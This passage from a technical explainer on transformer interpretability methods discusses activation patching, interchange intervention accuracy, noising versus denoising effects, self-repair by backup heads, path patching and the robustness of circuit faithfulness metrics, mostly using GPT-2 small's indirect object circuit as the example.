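The block input and block output are the same stream before and after block 8, so the rise from 11% to 69% means that this block writes most of the signal. The 69% alone would not be enough to show this, because a signal that was added in block 3 and stayed in the stream could give the same score. Within block 8, only the attention output and the MLP output add to the stream. The attention output reaches 48% and the MLP output 0%, which suggests that the signal comes from attention.

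The scores for the block input and the attention output do not add up to the score for the block output, and they need not. Patching the attention output leaves in place whatever block 7 wrote about the original prompt, which continues to favour the original answer. Patching the block output replaces both contributions. Block 7 shows a smaller rise of the same kind, as expected if the S-inhibition heads are in both layers.

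The 0% at the MLP input shows that the answer hardly depends on what this MLP layer does with the position signal. It doesn't show that the signal is absent, although Wu and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers carry little or no information about the position. The layer reads the stream just after attention has written to it, so the signal must be present in its input. Patching that input changes only what the layer reads, while the stream carries the original signal past it.

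### From the whole layer to single heads

Wu and colleagues next trained a separate direction on each head in layer 8. Every head scored 0%, including 8.6 and 8.10, the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads.

They then placed the heads' outputs side by side, before the matrix that mixes them, so that one direction could extend across several heads. When they left out one layer-8 head at a time, the score fell most without head 6 or head 10. When they rebuilt the set starting with the most important head, head 6 alone scored 0%, and heads 6 and 10 together scored less than 20%. The score recovered only as they added more heads. In layer 7, the largest drops came from leaving out heads 9 and 3. These four heads are exactly the S-inhibition heads of the original circuit, but scoring the layer-8 heads one by one would have missed both heads in that layer.

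Simple arithmetic can produce such zeros. The model starts out preferring the right name by about 3.3 logits. Suppose that patching any one of several heads takes away 1.2:

| Heads patched | Remaining logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | unchanged |
| 2 | 0.9 | unchanged |
| 3 | −0.3 | reversed |

Intervening on one or two heads would give an IIA of 0%, and intervening on three would give 100%, although each head contributes the same amount. Real prompts differ in their starting margin, so intervening on two heads would reverse the answer on the prompts with the smallest margins, and IIA would rise gradually with the number of heads.

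Wu and colleagues suggest that either the heads share the information or it emerges only when they act together. IIA cannot distinguish between these explanations, because heads whose effects simply add up would produce the same pattern.

Their further conclusion that all the heads in the layer are crucial is probably too strong. The scores varied with the order in which they added heads, which they attribute to the small dataset. The apparent spread also depends on the search method. Boundless DAS, which learns how many dimensions to use, used about 15% of the 768 available and distributed its weights much more evenly across the heads than the one-dimensional search did.

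A single head is too small a site for this signal. The other heads still supply the original position, so the answer does not change and the test gives a false negative. Intervening on the hidden layer of an MLP can instead give a false positive, because the layer's large kernel lets an optimiser produce an effect that the layer does not have in normal runs. If we ranked components by IIA alone, MLP 8, at 4%, would rank above every head in the layer.

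Enlarging the site helps distinguish the two errors. The score rises when the patch includes more heads, whereas most of the effect in MLP 8 disappears when the patch covers more of the layer. Pooling the heads is also less risky than searching an MLP's hidden activations. The twelve heads together have 768 values, and the matrix that follows is 768 by 768, so it does not necessarily have a kernel.

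Another low score may also be a false negative. Wu and colleagues searched the 16 tokens before the last one jointly at layer 7 and got an IIA of 3%. They infer that the position information is not distributed across tokens and emerges only at layer 8. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, however, earlier heads compute the position at the subject's second mention, and the S-inhibition heads read it from there. If the patch acts on the stream after block 7, S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 have already read the original signal, and only the two in layer 8 can read the patched one.

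### One patch, two verdicts

The MLP effect looks large by FLDD (46.7%) and small by IIA (4.2%), though both measures describe the same patched runs. On average, the logit difference falls from 3.3 to about 1.8. This lowers the odds for the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1, so the model still gives that name almost every time.

Makelov and colleagues consider 4.2% a substantial effect because several heads contribute to the answer, and they do not expect one component to reverse it on its own. Wu and colleagues want a score that measures how well a hypothesis predicts the model's behaviour, so they compare the 4.2% with the model's task accuracy of about 92% and consider it a failure.

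Their own head-level results make that reading hard to apply to single components. By the same standard, the search in head 8.6 also failed, yet they rank that head among the most important in the layer. FLDD avoids this problem but gives the spurious direction in MLP 8 a high score. Neither measure separates a real partial contributor from a spurious mediator. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as what each component writes in normal runs.

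Atticus Geiger, one of the critics, was later a joint lead author of *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. *MIB* uses IIA for every causal variable except those in indirect object identification, where it uses a graded measure. For that task, the researchers fit a linear model that predicts the logit difference from the subject's position and name, then measure the squared error between this prediction and the patched model's output. This penalises a patch that overshoots, unlike a search that rewards ever larger effects.

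The best assignment of whole heads used heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 for the position and head 8.10 for the name. Its mean squared error was 2.45 for the position and 2.82 for the name. Directions that DAS learned within the heads reduced these errors to 2.20 and 2.08. The improvement suggests that individual heads carry both signals, which would also explain why leaving out head 8.10 hurt the position score in the earlier experiment.

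### When the answer is already in the stream

A residual-stream patch at the final token captures everything that has arrived there, including, in late layers, the finished answer. To find where the answer appears, Wu and colleagues paired prompts at random and counted a patch as successful if the model gave the source prompt's indirect object. The correct name appeared at the final token from layer 9 onwards, one layer after the position signal was easiest to find.

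From then on, a successful patch may only copy the name. In the extreme case, after the last block, the model computes its logits only from the final token's stream. Replacing that whole vector reproduces the source prompt's output for any task, whichever components computed it. The position experiment avoids this problem because the right answer is the same on both prompts.

The name also seems to come from several heads. In layer 9, patching all the heads together scored only about 13%, and it took up to 11 heads to come close to that. Leaving head 9, the strongest name mover, out of the patch caused the largest drop, but patching it alone scored 0%. Name movers in layer 10 still read the original prompt after a layer 9 patch.

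In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues apply a similar safeguard to multiple-choice questions by changing both the position of the correct choice and the letters that label the choices. If the correct choice is third in the source prompt and a patch transfers only that position, the model should give the letter of the third choice in the prompt receiving the patch. If the patch transfers the finished answer, the model should give the source prompt's letter. In Llama-3.1 8B, patching the whole residual vector transferred the finished answer in 100% of cases at the best layer, but the position in only 68%. Patching a subspace learned by DAS transferred the position in 91%. Checking only for the source prompt's answer would have given a perfect score but revealed little about how the model chose it.

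The layer matters in the same way in much larger models. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied how Llama-70B finds an item of a given kind in a list, such as the fruit. Patching the residual stream at the last two tokens in an early layer transferred the criterion, so the model searched for a different kind of item. The same patch in a late layer copied the model's decision from the source prompt.

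### Groups of heads in larger models

In Llama-70B, the same researchers patched the attention heads' query vectors, which determine what a head attends to, instead of the heads' outputs. Patching one head was often too weak to change the answer, partly because other heads counteracted the change, so they trained a mask to select a group of heads. Transferring the queries of 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, made the model choose the item that met the source prompt's criterion in 86% of cases. Transferring the queries of 79 random heads never had this effect.

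Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give a finer breakdown for attention outputs. They studied how Llama 2-7B reassembles a word from fragments. For example, they split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". The model recovers the first word well and the second badly. They took the attention output at "or" from the first run, put it into the second, and measured how close the late residual stream came to the one that the intact word "poor" produces. A score of 100% means that the patched run came as close as the source run. These are the averages over 6,409 such pairs for layer 1, counting from zero:

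| Patched part of the attention output | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Head 27 | 17% |
| Heads 24 and 28 together | 7% |
| Heads 24, 27 and 28 together | 39% |
| Whole attention output | 53% |

This measure is graded, so it registers a partial contribution from one head where IIA might show nothing. The three heads together also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which is 24%. Because the measure is graded, a cut-off between answers can't explain the excess, and Busigin and Pinter conclude that the heads act jointly. However, the measure is based on cosine similarity, which is not linear, so some of the excess may come from that nonlinearity. The other heads account for the remaining 14 points, with each contributing little.

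The attention output loses almost all its influence when the two words share their first fragment instead of their last, as "folder" and "food" do when split after "fo". Patching it then closes only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output of the same layer closes 53%. Attention brings in information about the first fragment, which is now the same in both runs, and the MLP combines it with information about the second. Someone who studied only such pairs could easily conclude that attention has no role.

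He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, propose a reason why single heads are often the wrong unit. They trained replacements for the attention layers of two models, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Each replacement has thousands of small heads that each write along one direction, and only a few are active at a time. About a quarter of the small heads were spread across several of the original heads. One original head can also contain several small heads, so intervening on a single original head may capture only part of a signal or affect several signals at once.

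The number of heads that share a signal differs between tasks. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), patching most heads individually had little or no effect, but patching a handful of the top-ranked heads together recovered most of the change in behaviour. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

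## Why a head's measured importance depends on the other heads

To choose which heads to patch together, researchers usually rank them by the effect of patching each one alone. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, this ranking depends heavily on the direction of the patch. Putting the clean output of name mover 9.9 into a corrupted run raises the logit difference more than the same patch at any other head. Removing that output from a clean run has only about a ninth of the effect.

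*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the bypass. The bypass keeps its values from the prompt the model is running on, so the measured effect includes both the head's own contribution and how that contribution interacts with everything else.

### Four runs of the model

Let a be a clean prompt, a′ a corrupted one and M the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs in which the corrupted prompt keeps the sentence template but has three unrelated names. The head's output and its bypass can each come from either prompt, which gives four possible runs:

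| Bypass | Output of the head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | Y(a) |
| clean | corrupted | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| corrupted | clean | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| corrupted | corrupted | Y(a′) |

Noising compares the two runs with a clean bypass and gives the *natural indirect effect* (NIE). Denoising compares the two with a corrupted bypass and gives the *pure indirect effect* (PIE):

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

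PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Subtracting PIE from NIE leaves the *mediated interaction* (INT):

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

NIE = PIE + INT

INT is the amount by which the head's effect changes when the bypass switches from corrupted to clean. For head 9.9, PIE is +2.575 and INT is −2.281, so NIE is +0.294. The identity NIE = PIE + INT follows from algebra and holds for any component, but the size of INT has to be measured in each experiment.

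The same four-term expression appears in epidemiology, for example in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie that shows how large the interaction can be. A drug activates certain proteins, and the drug and the proteins cure the disease only in combination. If a cure counts as 1, PIE is 0 because activating the proteins in an untreated patient has no effect. NIE is 1 because blocking them in a treated patient prevents the cure, and all of this effect is interaction. If the drug and the proteins could each cure the disease alone, PIE would be 1, NIE 0 and INT −1.

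### The recanting witness

An experiment to measure only the effect along a head's own path faces an obstacle already identified in causal inference. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) examines when experiments can determine the effect of one variable on another along chosen paths only.

Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Suppose we want the effect of AZT on survival with antibiotic use held at the level it would have had without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so it must take the value it has with AZT along the direct path and the value it has without AZT along the antibiotic path. No patient shows both values, and Avin and colleagues proved that experiments cannot determine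 this effect. Experiments can determine the corresponding effect for painkillers, because in their model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

A variable in the position of pneumonia is called a *recanting witness* because it would have to respond to one treatment value on one path and a different value on the other. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the underlying restriction that a single edge leading out of the treatment can carry only one treatment value.

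In a transformer, the residual stream just before a component both feeds that component and continues past it. Isolating the path through the component would require the stream to have two values at once, the clean one where it enters the component and the corrupted one where it bypasses it. Every attention head and MLP layer has such a bypass, so this problem arises for all of them.

Denoising inserts a head's activation from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted prompt. This makes the pure indirect effect (PIE) easy to compute, but PIE describes a mixed state that neither prompt produces. It measures what the head can do when the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt, while the natural indirect effect (NIE) measures what the model loses without the head's clean activation when the rest runs on the clean prompt. Every measurement of the head depends on the state of the rest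 of the model.

### When the two measures agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derived what determines the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in its bypass, and Ψ the function that later layers apply to the stream to produce the logit difference. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

The matrix H̄ is the average of Ψ's second derivatives over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, so the interaction can be large only if the component and its bypass both change a lot and the later computation has curvature that couples the two changes.

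Suppose the component contributes one number, m, the bypass contributes another, b, and the later layers compute 2m + 3b + 1. Raising m by 1 adds 2 whatever b is, so INT is zero. INT is also zero for every other affine function (a linear function plus a constant), and for curved functions that add a term in m to a term in b, such as m² + b². If the later layers compute m·b instead, raising m by 1 adds b, so the component's effect depends entirely on the bypass. Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, so this kind of interaction can arise in many places in a transformer.

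The size of this dependence varies a great deal in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of components by NIE and by PIE. On subject–verb agreement the rank correlation was 0.996, so the direction of the patch hardly mattered. On indirect object identification with three-name corruption, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, so in the medium model one ranking barely predicts the other.

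The bound suggests that choosing a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one would reduce the interaction. Symmetric token replacement, which swaps a token for a similar one, does reduce it sharply, and the two rankings nearly match. But NIE then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including 5.5, which it ranks second under three-name corruption, because these heads contribute almost entirely through interaction.

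### Heads that one ranking misses

The table gives a selection of the circuit's 26 heads, with each one's rank among all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in brackets:

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | backup name mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
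| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 | +0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 | +0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

NIE understates the importance of heads that write the answer. Noising name mover 9.6 in a clean run raises the logit difference by almost half a logit, so the head ranks just above the two negative name movers at the bottom. A researcher who kept the 26 heads with the highest NIE would drop 9.6, and one who ranked heads by absolute NIE would keep it but mistake it for a harmful head. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

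PIE misses heads whose output later heads use to produce the answer. Head 8.6 ranks first by NIE and 133rd by PIE. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by PIE. These heads resemble the proteins in the drug example because their signal about the repeated name matters only if later heads are also processing the clean prompt. In a corrupted run with three different names, the names available to those later heads are the wrong ones.

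These are averages, and results on single prompts can differ a lot from them. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't recommend removing the interaction. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele's *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015), which argued that a quantity often treated as a statistical nuisance can carry clinical information. In this circuit, the sign of INT separates most name movers and their imitators from the heads that feed them. But it groups the negative name movers with the feeding heads, so it cannot replace experiments on pairs and groups of heads.

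### Backup heads and self-repair

A negative INT often occurs with *self-repair*, in which later components make up for part of what an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues observed this in 2022 when they knocked out all three name movers together and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now had a stronger direct influence on the output. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and could therefore make it robust to missing parts.

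McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. They gave the model factual prompts, replaced the output of one attention layer with values from other prompts, and measured how much each layer then contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer there lowers the logit by only about a third of the layer's direct contribution.

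*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the search for self-repair to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. It found self-repair in many later layers, but the effect was partial and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

They also found that possibly 30% of it comes from layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the logits. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the correct token's logit changes by

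(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 20, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the ablation shrinks the stream enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.4 − 0.51 = −0.11, so rescaling alone offsets almost four fifths of the 0.5 lost, without any other component compensating for the head. Division by the stream's length is a curved function, so it meets the condition for interaction in the bound above.

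### Which heads respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup head's NIE twice, once with the name movers intact and once with all three ablated. The values below for the second case follow from their figures:

| Head | Group | NIE, name movers intact | NIE, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.2 | backup | +0.05 | +0.31 |
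| 10.6 | backup | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| 10.10 | backup | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | backup | +0.11 | +0.13 |

Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 look like name movers but hardly respond to the loss of the name movers, so their negative INT must come from interaction with something else. Among the backups, 11.2 responds most strongly, and it normally favours the wrong name. The largest change is in 10.7, which is not a backup head. Its NIE rises by about 1.5, while the changes in all eight backups add up to about 1.1. Much of the apparent repair may therefore come from a head that stops opposing the answer, as the late MLP layers do in Chinchilla.

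In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the same comparison to search for backup heads. They ranked the other 141 heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grows once the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

This success is surprising if three of the eight backups don't respond. This may be because Gong and colleagues measured changes in the whole output distribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the difference between two names' scores. A head that began to raise both names' scores equally would affect only the first measure.

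Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

They describe backups as dormant, but a contribution of 0.57 before any ablation means that this group was already active. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on at all. They changed an upstream signal in steps, with a dose λ of 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal about the answer and −1 for the opposite signal. In that range, a later component's contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

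contribution = own + γλ

Consider a component with own = 0.8 and γ = −0.3. It contributes 0.5 in a normal run and 0.8 when the signal is removed. An experimenter who only ablates would see what looks like a backup switching on, but the same rule determines the component's contribution in both runs. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative γ a counterweight.

The main evidence comes from a task in which four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true or false. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of the response range. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

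On this account, part of the irregularity that Rushing and Nanda observed comes from the ablations themselves, because setting a component to zero or to its average is a different dose on every prompt. The straight line describes the response well for seven of the ten heads, but it doesn't explain why models have counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, compared with 30% for single heads on ordinary text, so its share evidently depends on the task and the site.

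### Ablating groups of heads

For two heads or two groups A and B, the cross-interaction xINT is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained:

effect of ablating both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

The xINT of two heads A and B equals the change in A's effect when B is ablated first. S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5 have an xINT of −0.50, so ablating 5.5 first reduces the effect of 8.6 from 1.21 to 0.71. Head 8.6 passes on information that 5.5 helps to supply, so it has less to pass on without 5.5. xINT is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that feed it.

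Every pair of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover has a positive INT. Without head 8.6, head 10.7 does half as much harm (0.62 instead of 1.25). Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have a positive INT, but only the test on pairs shows that they relate to head 8.6 in opposite ways.

MLP layers interact in the same way. In another task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the MLP layer in block 1 lowers the score by 0.37 and ablating the one in block 2 lowers it by 0.52, but ablating both lowers it by 1.11. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates their joint importance.

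Ablating all 26 heads in the indirect object circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads, which include those 26, lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating the 26 heads had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme prompts cannot account for the result.

The larger ablation takes every head's output from the corrupted run. This makes the final token's stream identical to the one in that run, because the last word is the same in both prompts and MLP layers don't move information between tokens. The 3.68 is therefore the effect of changing the prompt, which leaves the model with no information about either of the original names. Ablating only the circuit does more damage than that, so the remaining heads must be pushing towards the wrong name.

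The separate effects confirm it. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit, with the circuit intact, lowers the logit difference by 1.44. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52:

4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67

which matches the measured 3.68 up to rounding. Once the circuit is gone, the effect of ablating the other heads is 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08, so removing them now *raises* the logit difference by about 1.1. The same 118 heads help the model when the circuit works and mislead it when the circuit is missing. A label such as "helpful" or "irrelevant" for these heads would be true of only one of the two conditions.

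Heads within the circuit also interact. The separate NIEs of its 26 heads add up to about 5.7, compared with 4.75 for the group. A complete breakdown of these interactions would need a run for every subset of the 26, about 67 million runs, and each added head doubles that number. Wang and colleagues found the backups only because they knocked out whole groups of heads chosen by function, which automated searches that rank heads one at a time don't do.

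### Why compiled test models miss the problem

Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained language model with certainty, so researchers also test their methods on models they build themselves. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and mostly found no interaction.

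The way Tracr builds a model makes NIE and PIE likely to be equal. Tracr gives each variable of the program its own directions in the residual stream. If a head computes a variable and the later steps read only that variable, the output depends on the head alone, so NIE and PIE are equal. The bypass still changes with the prompt, but the change doesn't affect the output. Tracr also performs each step only once, so there are no spare copies to act as backups, and it leaves out layer normalisation, so no rescaling ties unrelated components together.

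A method can therefore score perfectly on most compiled models whether it uses noising or denoising. That score shows that the method can find a component whose effect doesn't depend on the others. It doesn't show whether the method would find head 9.6, which noising ranks near the bottom in GPT-2 small, or head 8.6, which denoising ranks near the bottom.

The indirect object circuit is a harder test because it has large interactions, but its labels are less certain than a compiler's. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads with an arbitrary cut-off, a 2% effect on the logit difference after the knockout, and three of the eight barely respond to that knockout in later measurements. Designers of compiled models could partly address this by choosing programs in which two steps are both needed or either one is enough, because the interaction would then be large and the correct answer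 still known.

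## Patching a whole component or one path out of it

Noising name mover 9.6 raises the logit difference by almost half a logit, which makes the head look harmful. But that patch mixes the head's direct effect on the logits with its effects through later heads, and path patching can separate the two.

### Four forward passes

Wang and colleagues patch the path from a sender, such as head 9.6, to a receiver. The receiver is either the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head. The replacement values come from a prompt with three unrelated names.

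1. Run the model on the three-name prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store every head's output again.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output from run 1 and all other heads frozen at their outputs from run 2. MLP layers and layer normalisation compute as usual. Record the value that would reach the receiver.
4. Run it on the original prompt with nothing frozen, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and compare the logit difference with that of run 2.

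Run 3 isolates the path by freezing the other heads. Their outputs stay fixed when the sender's output changes, so the change reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits.

A small linear example shows what this can reveal. Head A writes a = 1 on the original prompt and a = 0 on the other one. Its output adds 0.5a to the logit difference directly, but a later head B reads it and contributes −0.5a. Everything else contributes 2:

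y = 2 + 0.5a + b, where b = −0.5a

| Patched part | Direct term | Head B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | +0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| whole output of A | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| path from A to the logits | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| path from A to B | +0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Patching the whole head shows nothing, although each of its two paths moves the answer by half a logit.

The measured direct effect depends on which components the researcher freezes. If B were an MLP layer, Wang and colleagues' procedure would let it respond in run 3, and the direct effect of A would be zero. A researcher who also froze the MLP layers would still measure 0.5.

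Path patching also creates states that no prompt produces. In the third row of the table, B responds to a = 1 while the logits receive a = 0. Path patching avoids the recanting witness problem this way, because a researcher can compute a head's output on two prompts and send a different version to each component that reads it. But later layers then receive a mixture of two inputs, and a nonlinear layer may respond to the mixture differently than it would to either input alone.

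### Tracing the indirect object circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked back, using the heads found in each round as receivers in the next.

| Receiver | Senders with a large effect | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Final stream at END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | name movers |
| Final stream at END | 10.7, 11.10 (opposite sign) | negative name movers |
| Name movers' queries at END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition |
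| S-inhibition heads' values at S2 | four heads, two of each kind | duplicate token and induction |
| Induction heads' keys at the token after S1 | 2.2, 4.11 | previous token |

They then knocked out the three name movers and repeated the first round, which revealed the backup heads.

Patching head 9.6 lowered the logit difference in the first round, but patching its whole output raised it. Both experiments use three-name prompts and let MLP layers and normalisation respond, so the reversal must come from later heads. The order of the rounds also matters because head 8.6 doesn't stand out as a direct influence on the logits, even though it has the largest effect of any head when its whole output is noised. It stands out only once the name movers' queries are the receiver.

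The researchers had to choose which inputs to follow. They studied the name movers' queries because the value matrices seemed to copy whatever the head attended to, and because the indirect object comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. When they later followed the S-inhibition heads' keys as well as their values, they found three more heads. The patch also isolates a path only as far as the receiver. After a patch to a name mover's query, the outputs of all later heads can change, so the measured change in the logits combines the effects of many paths.

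### Whole paths from input to output

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through a network. Take two layers, f_0 and f_1, each with a residual connection:

G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Giving each occurrence its own copy turns this into

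f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0

A hypothesis lists the paths that matter. To test it, the researcher feeds the original prompt into those paths and another prompt into the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. For example, to test whether f_1 uses the output of f_0, the researcher changes only x_3.

They applied this to induction, the behaviour of continuing a repeated sequence, in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. In the usual explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, and a head in the second layer then finds where the current token occurred earlier and copies what came next. Written as a set of paths, this explanation accounted for only 28% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. The share rose to 73.5% when the researchers added paths through other first-layer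 heads, allowed matches on up to three tokens, and included one head's separate tendency to repeat earlier words. The heads in the usual explanation do matter, but much of the information reached the induction heads by other paths.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that path patching also has a blind spot, because it treats a set of paths as unimportant when their effects cancel. In the example with heads A and B, patching both paths together produces no change, just as the hypothesis that neither path matters predicts. Their effects appear only when each path is tested separately.

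There are too many paths to test each one separately. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks, a path can go through one of 12 heads or around them, and then through the MLP layer or around it. That makes 26 options per block and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths in total, even if one ignores token positions. Most researchers therefore work with *edges*, each of which links one component's output to one later component's input. *MechRL* (2026) reports roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

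### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

Ablating nodes and ablating edges also test a finished circuit differently. Node ablation replaces the output of every component outside the circuit but keeps all connections between the components inside it. Edge ablation also cuts any of those connections that are not part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its edges, but the 87% they reported comes from node ablation.

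Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit by ablating whole components and by ablating individual edges between them. Edge ablation gave substantially higher faithfulness scores. When they ablated edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which most closely matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

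That means the isolated circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does, so the cut connections must, on balance, have been reducing that advantage. It does not mean the circuit is better. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures in *MIB*. One rewards any circuit that performs well, and the other penalises distance from the full model's behaviour in either direction.

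Other choices moved the score too:

- Replacing average activations with those from a single three-name prompt lowered it. The drop was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions in the circuit, lowered it consistently.
- Averaging the percentages of individual prompts, instead of dividing one average logit difference by another, raised it substantially.

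The last of these is purely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing one average by the other gives 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores on single prompts varied widely even with the method fixed, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

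Part of this sensitivity arises because the ablation helps to define the task. Miller and colleagues studied a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all activations with averages gives about 33% accuracy, the rate of random guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport gives 0%, because the new values favour a wrong answer.

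Even when the program behind a model is known, the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. For example, one model compiled with Tracr computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing the edge's activations with those from another prompt preserves this information, so the edge can be left out of the circuit. Setting the edge to zero destroys the information, so the edge has to be included. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to find circuits and to define the right answer, all three search algorithms they tried recovered the circuits of two compiled models perfectly. They recommend testing a circuit defined by edges with edge ablation, and one defined at particular positions with ablation at those positions. For the remaining choices they see no single correct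 method, so researchers have to say which task they expect the circuit to perform.

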